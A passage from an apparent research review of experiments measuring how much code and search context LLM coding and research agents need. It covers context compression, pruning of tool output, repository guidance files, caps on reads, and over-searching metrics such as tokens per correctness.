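| None | 262 | 231 | 193 |
| Selected by SWEzze | 289 | 261 | 210 |
| Selected by LongCodeZip | 284 | 238 | 199 |

For GPT-5.2, the full supporting code averaged 15,690 tokens, and SWEzze cut it to about 2,400. With no supporting code, the model had only the issue and the fault location.

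The models solved 4 to 8 fewer issues with none of the supporting code than with all of it. Jia and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance tests for these results. When Sam-Bodden repeated an identical run, about 9 percent of outcomes differed. At that rate, a difference of 7 issues in 500 would be unremarkable. The losses may therefore be noise, although all three models solved fewer issues. With SWEzze, GPT-5.2 solved 23 more issues than with the full code and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 22 more, which is harder to explain by chance.

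The models in the "none" row probably still saw some code. Their prompts averaged 2,255 tokens for GPT-5.2 and 6,359 for DeepSeek-V3.2, much longer than a typical issue. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on the same 500 issues with no code and no location, and the model resolved only 18. GPT-5-mini is a weaker model, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference between 18 and 262. GPT-5.2 could largely do without the code around the fault, but not without the faulty code itself.

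### Why the supporting code added so little

One explanation is that most repairs don't need the supporting code, but some of it was apparently useful, because GPT-5.2 resolved 27 more issues with SWEzze's selection from it than with none. The rest of the code apparently cancelled most of the benefit.

Distraction could explain that loss. Sepidband and colleagues describe a bug in SymPy, a Python algebra library, that caused it to ignore the third coordinate when calculating the distance between a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional point. With only the faulty code highlighted, the model correctly set the missing coordinate to zero. When the prompt also pointed to related geometry classes, the model edited the same lines but made the program reject points of different dimensions. The model found the right place both times, so the additional material seems to have changed how it interpreted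 what the program should do.

Whether a piece of code misleads a model can also depend on what else the model sees. In a case from Jia and colleagues, an issue asked for a length limit on a username field. Two programs for shortening code kept little besides one function, which checks whether a field is hidden. Given this shortened code, the repair model added a needless condition about hidden fields, and the tests failed. The model had resolved the same issue when it was given all the supporting code and when it was given none of it.

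Long inputs may reduce performance somewhat even without misleading content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as inputs grew longer, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. Those losses may not apply to the prompts here, which averaged only about 17,000 tokens for GPT-5.2 when they included all the supporting code.

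The models may also have learned these popular repositories in training, and a model that has learned how Django works needs less of Django's code in the prompt. The repair would still depend on the supporting code, but the model would have learned the relevant information in training. The experiment can't distinguish this from a repair that never depended on the code.

*Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check, using more recent issues from less familiar projects. It tested models on 300 issues created between January 2025 and May 2026, each from a different repository. GPT-5.6 resolved 8.7 percent from the issue alone, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 13.0 percent. With the files that the developers had edited, they resolved 49.3 and 46.3 percent, so the models needed to see those files. But the experiment doesn't compare edited code with and without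 its surroundings, so it doesn't show how much supporting code an unfamiliar project requires.

A repair can also fail because of how the experimenter removed the code. Jia and colleagues inspected 30 issues that GPT-5.2 resolved with the full code but not with a shortened version. They attributed 5 failures to distracting code that remained, 8 to poor choices between similar pieces of code, and 17 to damage to the code's structure. Those 17 failures do not show that the repair needed all the removed code.

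### When additional files helped

Sepidband and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on extra context. They always told GPT-5-mini which files the developers had edited, except in the test with no code, and compared 61 combinations of files, functions and lines. These are the results when the prompt singled out no functions or lines:

| Files shown | Average files | Average tokens | Issues resolved |
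|---|---|---|---|
| Edited files only | 1.25 | 12,131 | 281 |
| Also files linked to them by imports | 18.12 | 96,237 | 297 |
| Also related files chosen by a language model | 8.54 | 58,273 | 303 |

The best of the 61 combinations resolved 317 issues. It used the files chosen by a language model and pointed out related functions and the exact lines to edit.

Adding the model-chosen files beat using the edited files alone in 19 of 20 ways of marking functions and lines. The statistical test gives a p-value of 0.00005, but it treats the 20 comparisons as independent. They all use the same 500 issues, with one attempt per issue in each setting, so the result is weaker evidence about other issues than the p-value suggests.

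When the language model ranked the repository's files, its prompt included the files, functions and lines that the developers had changed to make the repair. A real agent wouldn't have this information, so it would probably choose worse files.

Even with this advantage, the extra files added about 46,000 tokens per issue and led to only 22 more repairs in 500 issues, or about a million tokens for each additional repair. Most of that reading turned out to be unnecessary, but skipping it without losing those repairs would have required knowing in advance which 22 issues it would help.

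Code outside the files a patch edits can help a model fix a bug. In one example, a Django function wrongly rejected some fields whose values were guaranteed to be unique. Given only the edited file, GPT-5-mini wrote its own uniqueness check, which missed how Django defines the guarantee. When it was also given the files linked by imports, it used Django's existing list of such guarantees, and the repair worked.

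These results conflict with those of Jia and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. With well-chosen supporting code, GPT-5.2 resolved 27 more issues and GPT-5-mini resolved 22 more, about 5 percent of the benchmark in each case. The experiments differ mainly in how much unneeded code the models received along with the supporting code.

### Whole files, outlines and edited code alone

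Sam-Bodden gave the model the right places to edit and varied how much of the rest of each file it saw. The test covered 70 issues, which were all those in SWE-bench Verified whose reference patch changes at least two files, except one whose reference patch failed in its own test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a patch for each issue and could retry up to twice if its edits did not match the code. It could not run tests or open other files.

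One version gave the model the whole of each edited file. Another gave it the edited code in full and reduced the rest of the file to an outline of classes and function signatures (a function's name and inputs). The shortest version left out the rest of the file.

| Code shown | Issues resolved, of 70 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 | 25,426 |
| Edited code plus outlines | 23 | 8,629 |
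| Edited code alone | 25 | 6,876 |

Before collecting the data, Sam-Bodden registered the hypothesis that the outlines would help, but the model resolved two fewer issues with them than without them. To compare two versions, Sam-Bodden used the exact McNemar test, which counts only the issues the model resolved with one version and not the other. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both versions were equally good.

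| Comparison | Resolved only with the first | Resolved only with the second | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines against edited code alone | 4 | 6 | 0.754 |
| Outlines against whole files | 7 | 3 | 0.344 |
| Edited code alone against whole files | 7 | 1 | 0.070 |

None of these differences is significant at the 0.05 level. The test of the registered hypothesis had little power to detect a small benefit. Ten issues decided the result, and at least nine would have had to favour the outlines for p to fall below 0.05. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but not a modest one.

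In a follow-up, Sam-Bodden also tried adding a short description of the order in which the edited functions call other code. The model resolved 26 issues with the description and 23 without it. It resolved four issues only with the description and one only without it (p = 0.375).

The comparison with whole files has a confound. Sam-Bodden built both shortened versions around the code that the developers edited, which gave the model a hint about where to make its changes that the whole files did not. A higher score for the shortened versions could come from less distraction, from the hint, or from both.

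Sepidband and colleagues' results show roughly how much such a hint helps. GPT-5-mini resolved 281 issues when given the whole edited files and 299 when the prompt also named the functions and lines to edit, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. Sam-Bodden's gap between whole files and edited code alone was 8.6 points. The two studies used different models and issues, and both figures are uncertain, but the hint could plausibly explain a good part of Sam-Bodden's gap.

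Comparing the outlines with the edited code alone avoids this problem, because both versions reveal the same locations. It would still have put the outlines at a slight disadvantage, because the model sometimes copied text from them that did not exist in the real files. The model had to retry on 24 issues with the outlines, compared with 15 when it saw only the edited code.

The model failed on 45 of these 70 tasks when given the edited code, so the experiment does not show that this code was sufficient for most of them. It solved only one of those 45 when given whole files. The other 44 may have needed code from files that no version included, or the repairs may have been too hard for a model that could not test its work.

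### Summaries and altered text

An agent could read less by using descriptions of code instead of the code itself. To test this, Sam-Bodden took 15 classes from three Python projects and wrote three questions about how each class behaves, based on the projects' tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions using one form of the code at a time, and a model from another company graded the answers.

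| Material shown | Correct answers, of 45 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 27 | 1,124 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 165 |
| Summary by a much smaller model | 4 | 180 |
| Signatures and the code's own documentation | 6 | 212 |

The summaries never led to a correct answer where the source code had led to a wrong one. A better summarizer made no difference, but both summarizers were limited to 180 tokens, and longer summaries might have kept more of the necessary detail. The questions were also about behaviour rather than repairs, so the result shows what short summaries leave out but doesn't measure how many repairs would fail.

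To edit code, a model needs its exact text as well as its meaning. Yang and colleagues deleted a fifth of the tokens in every line of the code they had selected, while keeping the same files. GPT-5.6's resolve rate fell from 43.7 to 34.0 percent, mainly because fewer of its patches matched the real files. An agent that already knows what a function does may still need to open it before changing it, and a measure based on what the agent learned would not capture why that read was needed.

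Yet models do not always need to see every line the developers changed, so the lines in a reference patch are not a strict minimum. Yang and colleagues tested SweRank, a program that selects whole functions likely to contain the fault. On 54 percent of the issues, its selection included a file that needed editing but left out at least one of the changed lines. GPT-5.6 still resolved 37 percent of those issues. The missing lines were often imports, constants or other code outside functions.

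### What finding the place adds

Most of these experiments give the model the location to edit, so they can't show how much code an agent must read to find it. For example, an agent may open a form handler, see that it calls a validator, and find the fault in the validator. If an experimenter supplies the validator's location, delta debugging will discard the handler as unnecessary, even though the agent found the bug by reading it.

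The same problem affects checking a patch. A model that writes a single patch cannot run the tests, read a failure and open another file to understand it, so the experiments count none of that reading as necessary.

Yang and colleagues come closer to including the search. Their selector gives the model a list of file names and prompts it twice to name the files that must change. It keeps the files that appear in both answers, then adds short passages the model requests from other files. The model never browses the repository freely. The table compares the results with those from simpler selections, as percentages of the 300 issues.

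| Code shown | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Passages chosen by BM25 | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| Files and passages the model chose | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| Files the developers edited | 49.3 | 46.3 |

GPT-5.6 scored 5.7 percentage points lower when it had to choose the files than when it received the edited files, while Claude Opus 5's score did not drop. Choosing the files also roughly doubled the price of GPT-5.6's calls, from 7.5 cents to about 15 cents per issue. This increase applies to a fixed procedure that works mostly from file names, and an agent that opens and rejects files could spend far more.

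GPT-5.6 also did better with a slightly wider selection. Its resolve rate rose from 43.7 to 47.7 percent when it saw every file that appeared in either of its two answers, instead of only those in both. The context grew by about 2,300 tokens, and precision, the share of selected files that the developers had edited, fell from 71 to 66 percent. The additional files were a reasonable hedge against choosing the wrong ones, although the wider selection looks more wasteful when judged by precision alone.

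The removal experiments are more useful for judging an agent that has already located the code to edit, for example because the issue names the faulty function. Such an agent no longer needs to read other files to find the fault, but it may still be unclear whether the repair needs supporting code. For GPT-5.2, SWEzze's selection raised the chance of success from 0.524 to 0.578, so reading about 2,400 tokens of well-chosen code was worthwhile if it cost less than 0.054 of the value of a repair. Reading all 15,690 tokens that Agentless retrieved raised the chance only to 0.532, so it was worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.008 of that value. An agent would need another reason to keep reading that much after finding the fault, such as a failed test or a sign that the same bug occurs elsewhere.

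## Experiments that add or remove context while an agent works

In single-attempt experiments, a model has only the code the researchers show it, whereas a running agent can reopen files. If an agent still succeeds after researchers remove a file's contents from its context partway through a run, the contents did not have to stay there, but the agent may still have needed to read them. It may have already used them in an edit, noted the main point in its reasoning, or fetched them again.

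### Deleting output before or after the agent sees it

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, separated the two questions by varying when they deleted tool output. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, which has its own file viewer and editor. After each turn (one call to the model and the tool calls that follow), they randomly chose whether to replace the tool output with a short deletion notice. They made the replacement either two turns later (delayed deletion) or before the agent saw the output (immediate deletion).

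The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each agent solved. The first row is an average of five runs.

| Outputs deleted (%) | Mini-SWE-agent, delayed | Mini-SWE-agent, immediate | Trae agent, delayed | Trae agent, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| 25 | 72 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| 50 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| 75 | 70 | 56 | 70 | 66 |
| 100 | 69 | 14 | 70 | 0 |

The agents had to see tool output, but they rarely had to keep it for long. Mini-SWE-agent, however, solved 14 tasks without seeing any output, perhaps by using the issue text or its memory of the published fix.

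With immediate deletion at the 50 percent level, the median run grew by 86 percent for Mini-SWE-agent and 111 percent for Trae agent, partly because the agents fetched the missing material again. The 50 percent row therefore does not mean that half of the reading was unnecessary.

Because the deletions were random, comparing re-reads of deleted and retained output shows how often the agents re-read a file because its contents were gone. When half of the outputs were deleted after two turns, Trae agent later re-read 27 percent of the deleted file contents and 9 percent of those it still had. The difference suggests that it still needed about 18 percent of the file contents it had read and would otherwise have used the copies in its context. For Mini-SWE-agent, the figures were 18 and 12 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The agents never re-read most of the deleted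 files, but they had probably finished using many of them by then. In undisturbed runs, Mini-SWE-agent typically edited a file one turn after last reading it, and Trae agent did so after four turns.

Delayed deletion probably caused a small loss. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also tried deleting random parts of each output, for a total of 14 delayed tests on tool output across the two agents. Only one test showed a significant loss, but the agent scored below its usual level in 13 of the 14, and the average shortfall was nearly three tasks. A real loss of that size would be easy to miss in any one test. The tests share the same tasks and baselines, so they aren't independent.

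### Hiding old output

In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule, replacing tool outputs more than ten turns old with a placeholder and keeping all of the agent's reasoning and commands. They ran SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Solved, full history (%) | Solved, old output hidden (%) | Cost per task, full history | Cost per task, old output hidden |
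|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | $1.12 | $0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | $0.51 | $0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | $1.29 | $0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | $0.41 | $0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | $0.56 | $0.24 |

Hiding old output cut the cost by about half or more in four of the five cases. Success changed significantly only for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, where it fell. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that the most recent context is often enough for a coding agent, although the agents also kept their own notes on what they had read earlier.

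How long output must stay in view depends on the harness as well as the task. In a test on 50 tasks with OpenHands, the ten-turn limit drastically reduced success, and the agent needed a window of 58 turns to do well. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, which use up turns.

### Deleting useless, repeated and expired material

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, removed material according to its content. They inspected 100 trajectories and found three kinds of waste:

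- useless information, such as cache files in a directory listing;
- redundant information, such as code that appears in a read, in the edit command and again in the editor's reply;
- expired information, such as the files an agent opened while looking for the faulty one.

The AgentDiet system uses a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, to shorten any step of more than 500 tokens once it is two steps old. In one example, a test log took up most of a 1,995-token step, and 1,714 of the step's tokens were waste, mainly a list of passing tests. AgentDiet cut the step to 259 tokens. The agent had good reason to run the tests, and the waste came from how the test program reports results.

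Xiao and colleagues evaluated AgentDiet with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 300 in other programming languages. AgentDiet reduced input tokens by 40 to 60 percent and total cost, including the cost of GPT-5 mini, by 21 to 36 percent. The success rate changed by between −1 and +2 percentage points.

In a preliminary test on 100 tasks, deleting every long step after the delay lowered the number solved from 65 to 58 and raised the average number of steps from 39.7 to 45.4. When GPT-5 mini chose what to delete, the agent solved 65 tasks and averaged 38.9 steps, so the agent seems to have rarely needed to look again for what was removed.

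Expired information is the most important category for judging a search, because the agent may have had good reason to open files it no longer needs. In *TraceLite*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent has to keep the record of its search, using GPT-5.6-Luna on 100 tasks. The agent resolved 77 tasks when it worked normally and 78 when it started from the code location that a search had identified, without the history of that search. Starting from the location reduced the average input from about 251,000 tokens to 175,000. The agent could work without the record of the search, but a search was still needed to find the location.

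Deleting surplus text does not always save money. Many providers charge much less for the opening part of a prompt if it matches the start of the previous prompt, and rewriting an old turn forfeits that discount for everything after it. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues assumed that repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price. Under that assumption, none of their 42 tests with delayed deletion had a lower estimated cost than keeping the full history, though 26 did when all input cost the same. AgentDiet still saved money with the discount, probably because it rewrites only long steps and removes most of their content.

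The discount also makes it cheaper to read a file the task doesn't require. If an agent reads a 2,000-token file and then calls the model 30 more times, the file adds 60,000 tokens to the bill at full price. With the discount, it adds the equivalent of 7,800 full-price tokens. On cost alone, a small chance that the file will help can therefore justify keeping it.

### Filtering files before the agent sees them

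Filtering a file before the agent sees it comes closer to preventing the read. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent attach a question, such as how the code handles authentication, to a command that reads files. A small model scores each token's relevance to the question and averages the scores over each line. The agent receives only the lines that score above a threshold. If it attaches no question, it gets the full output, so it can always retrieve the missing lines.

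Wang and colleagues added the filter to Mini-SWE-agent and ran it on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | Issues resolved | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 353 | 51.0 | 911,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the filter | 360 | 41.7 | 701,000 |
| GLM-4.6 | 277 | 49.3 | 791,000 |
| GLM-4.6 with the filter | 283 | 36.6 | 488,000 |

The gains of seven and six issues are too small to show that the filter improves repair. If the outcomes with and without it were independent, the 95 percent interval for Claude would run from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The reduction in tokens is also uncertain, because a chart in the same paper shows 39 percent for Claude instead of 23.

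The filter may not explain the whole drop in steps. The filtered agent had instructions to prefer reading whole files to searching first, and to read widely before editing because it would have one chance and no tests. Following these instructions could reduce the number of steps even if the filter removed nothing.

In one task, fixing a Django bug in which a copied database query still shared data with the original, the agent read far more without the filter than with it. The unfiltered agent paged through many files in small segments and hit its limits after 164 steps and 7.0 million tokens, with 59 reads and 39 searches. The filtered agent went straight to the file that defines queries and finished in 56 steps and 1.2 million tokens, with 20 reads and 10 searches. The published settings for the filtered agent allow 250 steps and three dollars per task. If the unfiltered agent had the same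 limits, it must have reached the spending limit, because it stopped well short of 250 steps.

Wang and colleagues chose this run to illustrate a large benefit. A second unfiltered attempt might have found the right file sooner. The failed run also included 25 edits, so reading was not its only problem. In the other case they describe, both agents succeeded, and the filtered agent took six more steps.

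A shorter run does not prove that a filter removed only unneeded code. On a subset of 50 tasks, Wang and colleagues compared their filter, SWE-Pruner, with four other ways of shortening what the agent reads. All five reduced the number of steps, by 15 to 23 percent. The agent resolved 31 tasks with no filter and 32 with SWE-Pruner, but only 25 to 28 with the other methods. Some runs with those other methods probably ended early because the agent lacked something it needed.

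Filtering can also make an agent open more files. Wang and colleagues found that when GLM-4.6 answered questions about three repositories, the filter reduced its tokens by 29 to 54 percent but increased its steps by 29 to 41 percent, and the model explored more files before answering. Whether the model gathered more or less context in these runs therefore depends on whether one counts files or tokens.

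### Adding guidance about the repository

Many projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the repository to coding agents and tells them how to work in it. If an overview helps an agent find the right code, the agent should search less. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four combinations of model and harness, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They used the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones, called CTXBench, from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had supplied guidance files.

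The table compares each kind of file with no file, averaged over the four agents.

| Guidance file | Tasks | Change in success (%) | p | Additional steps | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 | 0.87 | 2.45 | 20% |
| Written by a model | CTXBench | −2 | 0.37 | 3.92 | 23% |
| Written by developers | CTXBench | +2.4 | 0.21 | 3.34 | up to 19% |

Neither the developers' guidance files nor the models' changed success significantly compared with no file, although the developers' files did better than the models' (p = 0.038). Agents with a guidance file searched more, read more files and ran more tests. The guidance files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps before an agent first touched a file that the developers' patch changed.

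For GPT-5.1 mini, that path became significantly longer. The model ran several commands to find the guidance files and then read them, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already placed their contents in its context. These searches and reads are among the clearest cases of excess gathering in any of the experiments.

The agents did most of the other additional work because the files told them to. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the files mentioned it and almost never otherwise. If an agent reads more because a file recommends it, the additional reading is weak evidence that the agent tends to seek information for its own sake.

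The additional reading may still have been useful, even though the success rate did not change. The guidance may have helped on some tasks and misled the agent on others, and the tests would not detect whether the agent followed a project's conventions more closely. Each agent also attempted each task only once.

The effect of added material may depend on when it arrives. *REM* (2026), a proposal for giving coding agents a memory of earlier runs, argues that such material can help an agent that has run out of hypotheses but derail one that has already located the fault. Guidance supplied at the start of every run can't be reserved for agents that are stuck.

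### Capping how much an agent may read

A cap limits an agent to a certain number of steps, reads or tokens. If researchers repeat the same tasks with different caps, the change in success estimates what further gathering is worth. Let S(k) be the share of tasks an agent resolves when it may make at most k reads, and r(k) the average number of reads it then makes. The value of each additional read between caps k and m is

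(S(m) − S(k)) / (r(m) − r(k))

Suppose an agent produces these results:

| Cap on reads | Average reads made | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 50% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 65% |
| 20 | 12.0 | 70% |
| 40 | 15.0 | 70% |

Raising the cap on reads from 5 to 10 adds 3.2 reads and 15 percentage points of success, or about 0.047 repairs per additional read. Raising it to 20 adds 0.0125 repairs per additional read, and the last increase adds none. If a read is worthwhile only when it adds at least 0.01 repairs, the cap should be 20, since a higher one adds no repairs.

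The average can hide large differences between tasks. The five points gained by raising the cap from 10 reads to 20 might come from one task in twenty that can't be solved with fewer reads, while the extra reads don't help on the other tasks. An agent that can't tell in advance which tasks need the extra reads still has reason to continue on all of them. If it can tell, for instance because the issue names the faulty function, researchers should plot a separate curve for each kind of task.

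Properly testing a cap on reads requires rerunning the agent and telling it the limit. Applying the cap to records of finished runs saves money but tends to underestimate success under low caps. A run that made 18 reads would count as a failure under a cap of 10, even though an agent that knew about the cap might have searched more selectively or attempted a repair sooner.

Most experiments cap the length of a run to stop runaways, but a single fixed cap gives only one point on the curve. It can still reveal that agents kept working after completing a repair. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted all of Trae agent's reasoning and tool output after two turns, 92 of its 100 runs reached the 200-turn limit, yet it solved 43 tasks. Only eight runs ended earlier, so at least 35 of the capped runs must have had a working patch when they were stopped. However, these agents had lost most of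 the record of their work, so they had little way to tell that they were done.

### What would show excess gathering

To show that an agent read more than it needed, experimenters have to prevent the extra reading and find that the agent succeeds just as often. Suppose an agent has repaired the faulty line named in an issue and the available tests pass. In a random half of such runs, the harness could then block the agent from opening files it has not yet read, while still letting it run tests and return to earlier files. If both halves passed hidden tests equally often, the further reading did not help repairs in that situation.

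Blocking an agent's reads can take account of what the agent knew, which a reference set cannot. When reads are blocked in many runs that looked alike to the agent, the result averages over what the unopened files might have contained, including the rare cases in which another file contains a second bug. The value of information is averaged in the same way. The result applies only to the agent tested, since another might make better use of the same files.

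The refusal should also be easy for the agent to understand. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues immediately deleted half of each tool output at random, Trae agent solved 29 tasks, compared with 73 when they deleted half of the outputs entirely and replaced each with a notice. The agent sometimes mistook the fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. A loss like that comes from how the experiment hides material, so it is weak evidence of how much the agent needed to read.

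The experiment also needs enough runs to rule out a modest drop in success rate. If an agent succeeds 75 percent of the time, each group needs about 1,600 independent runs to give a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points on the difference between groups. With 100 runs in each group, the interval is plus or minus 12 points, so the 78 and 77 tasks resolved in *TraceLite* are compatible with a loss of about 11 points from starting without the search history. Using the same tasks in both groups and repeating each task several times both narrow the interval, but a single pass through 100 tasks is rarely enough to establish that the missing context made no difference.

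## What search and research agents need to read

A coding task comes with a patch, which at least shows one place where the work had to happen, but a correct answer to a question doesn't show which documents it depended on, and many documents could have supplied it. Suppose an answer requires three facts, each stated in four documents, and no document states more than one of them. Then there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 minimal sets of three documents. An agent that reads one document per fact has everything it needs, but if researchers label all 12 documents as needed, the agent's recall is only 3/12, or 0.25. If they label just one of the 64 sets and the agent chose each fact's document at random, its recall also averages 0.25.

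A report also has no fixed end, because another source could always add something. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that the right stopping point depends on the purpose. Stopping early is adequate in casual conversation, while a long search can be justified in medical diagnosis if it lowers the chance of error. Legal research requires such full coverage that the idea of searching too much barely applies.

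Most experiments therefore use questions with short answers that researchers can check. Their results may not carry over to long reports, which a document can improve without changing any single answer.

### Answering with and without search

Over-searching means calling a search tool when the search does not improve the answer. To measure it, Xie and colleagues built OverSearchQA, a set of questions of which about half have an answer and half do not. The paper gives a total of 1,188 questions, but its three categories add up to 1,158:

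- questions whose answer nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup;
- questions with a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay;
- questions that leave out something essential, such as what the capital of Georgia is, which could mean the country or the US state.

For each group, the researchers chose answerable questions of similar length and meaning, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which includes saying that the answer is unknown or asking what the user meant. The unanswerable questions resemble the coding tasks with nothing to find.

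Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Answered, no search | Answered, with search | Abstained, no search | Abstained, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| False premise | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
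| Missing information | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 |

Across all categories, search raised correct answers from 55.5 to 68.8 percent and lowered correct abstentions from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. Most of the drop in abstentions comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7 to 50.2 percent. Seven of the eight still abstained less often with search, so search probably does some harm to abstention, but much less than the drop in the overall average.

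One likely reason is that documents mostly record what people know. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. The models abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated this, but only 16 to 20 percent of the time when all of it seemed to support some answer. An agent looking for something that doesn't exist will therefore rarely find a page that gives it a reason to stop.

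Some of these questions are a fairly clean test for excess gathering, because the wording alone shows that no document can help. For example, no web page can reveal which Georgia a user meant. A search about the 2030 World Cup is easier to justify, since a model may not know today's date.

### Tokens per correctness

Xie and colleagues combine cost and success in one score. If a model generates g tokens for a question, receives x tokens as input and makes s searches, then

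cost = g + 0.25x + 500s

tokens per correctness (TPC) = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses

In TPC, a correct response is either a right answer or a right abstention. The weights come from typical prices, at which an input token costs a quarter as much as a generated one and a search costs about as much as 500 generated tokens. Lower scores are better, and with search, the nine models' average TPC doubled from 382 to 765.

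A higher TPC does not prove that the searches were unnecessary. Suppose a model answers ten questions using 300 tokens each and gets six right, for a TPC of 500. With search, it uses 1,500 tokens per question and gets eight right, for a TPC of 1,875. Search added two correct answers, at 6,000 extra tokens each. Whether that was too many depends on how much a correct answer is worth, which the formula does not include. Xie and colleagues still count this as over-searching, because token use rose faster than the number of correct answers.

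A cap on the number of searches gives better evidence. They tested o4-mini, a reasoning model, under different caps:

| Searches allowed | Correct responses (%) | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9 | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9 | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8 | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1 | 9,120 |

Raising the cap from 3 to 19 searches nearly doubled the TPC without improving overall accuracy. Within that total, correct answers rose until the cap reached about seven, while correct abstentions fell from 52.3 percent with no search to 46.3 percent. The TPC values are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same model had a TPC of only 1,020 with up to ten searches, so the shape of the TPC curve is more reliable than its values.

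In another test, Xie and colleagues took the questions that six models had answered correctly and made each model answer after only its first few searches. They defined the number of searches needed as the smallest number that still produced a correct answer. The models had made 0.62 searches per question on average and needed 0.36. They therefore searched about 70 percent more than necessary, but this was only about one unneeded search for every four questions.

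This test can understate or overstate waste. Because it only cuts searches from the end, a useless first search counts as needed if the second one found the answer. But if the model guesses correctly after one search, a second search that would have replaced the guess with evidence counts as excess. The test also excludes every question the model got wrong, and some of the longest pointless searches may have been on those questions.

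### Effort, noisy sources and long conversations

Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models over-search more. When they raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its TPC rose from 517 to 1,492, while correct answers barely changed, from 74.1 to 74.6 percent, and correct abstentions went from 46.6 to 45.4 percent. However, TPC includes the text a model generates while reasoning, so it could have tripled without any additional searches. In the test that cut searches from the end, o4-mini had made 0.41 searches per question, half as many as GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length before it answers. The comparison is limited because the two models were correct on different questions, but it gives little support to the idea that reasoning itself makes a model search more.

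OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, a system built for long research tasks, had a TPC of about 38,900, or 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search. It also answered more questions correctly than the simpler systems and abstained less often. Most of that work was probably unnecessary for questions this short, although a system designed to write reports may not have been able to answer with less.

Source quality also affected TPC. Six models averaged a TPC of 2,607 when searching general web text with Wikipedia removed, compared with 733 when searching an up-to-date Wikipedia. Their accuracy on answerable questions was similar, at 70.1 percent with the web text and 71.4 percent with Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues describe the higher TPC as worse over-searching, but if useful pages are harder to find, a model has to search more to reach the same accuracy, just as a coding agent has to open more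 files when an issue gives few clues.

In conversations of up to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on a final unanswerable question if the earlier questions had all been answerable. When the earlier questions had been unanswerable, its abstentions held steady or rose slightly. The TPC grew with conversation length in every case, perhaps partly because the earlier turns add to the model's input.

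When the prompt explicitly allowed the six models to abstain, their average TPC fell from 733 to 555 and correct abstentions rose from 50 to 60 percent, while correct answers fell by 1.5 points. Some of the unneeded work therefore came from how the models understood the task rather than from a fixed tendency to search.

### Whether the model already knew

A more direct way to judge a search is to ask the model the same question without it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, did this with R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two small models trained to use a search engine. They cut off each run just before a search and added a sentence in which the model says it will answer from its own knowledge. Another model then judged whether the new answer matched the agent's answer with the search.

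over-search rate = searches that left the answer the same / all searches

under-search rate = wrong answers in steps without a search / all steps without a search

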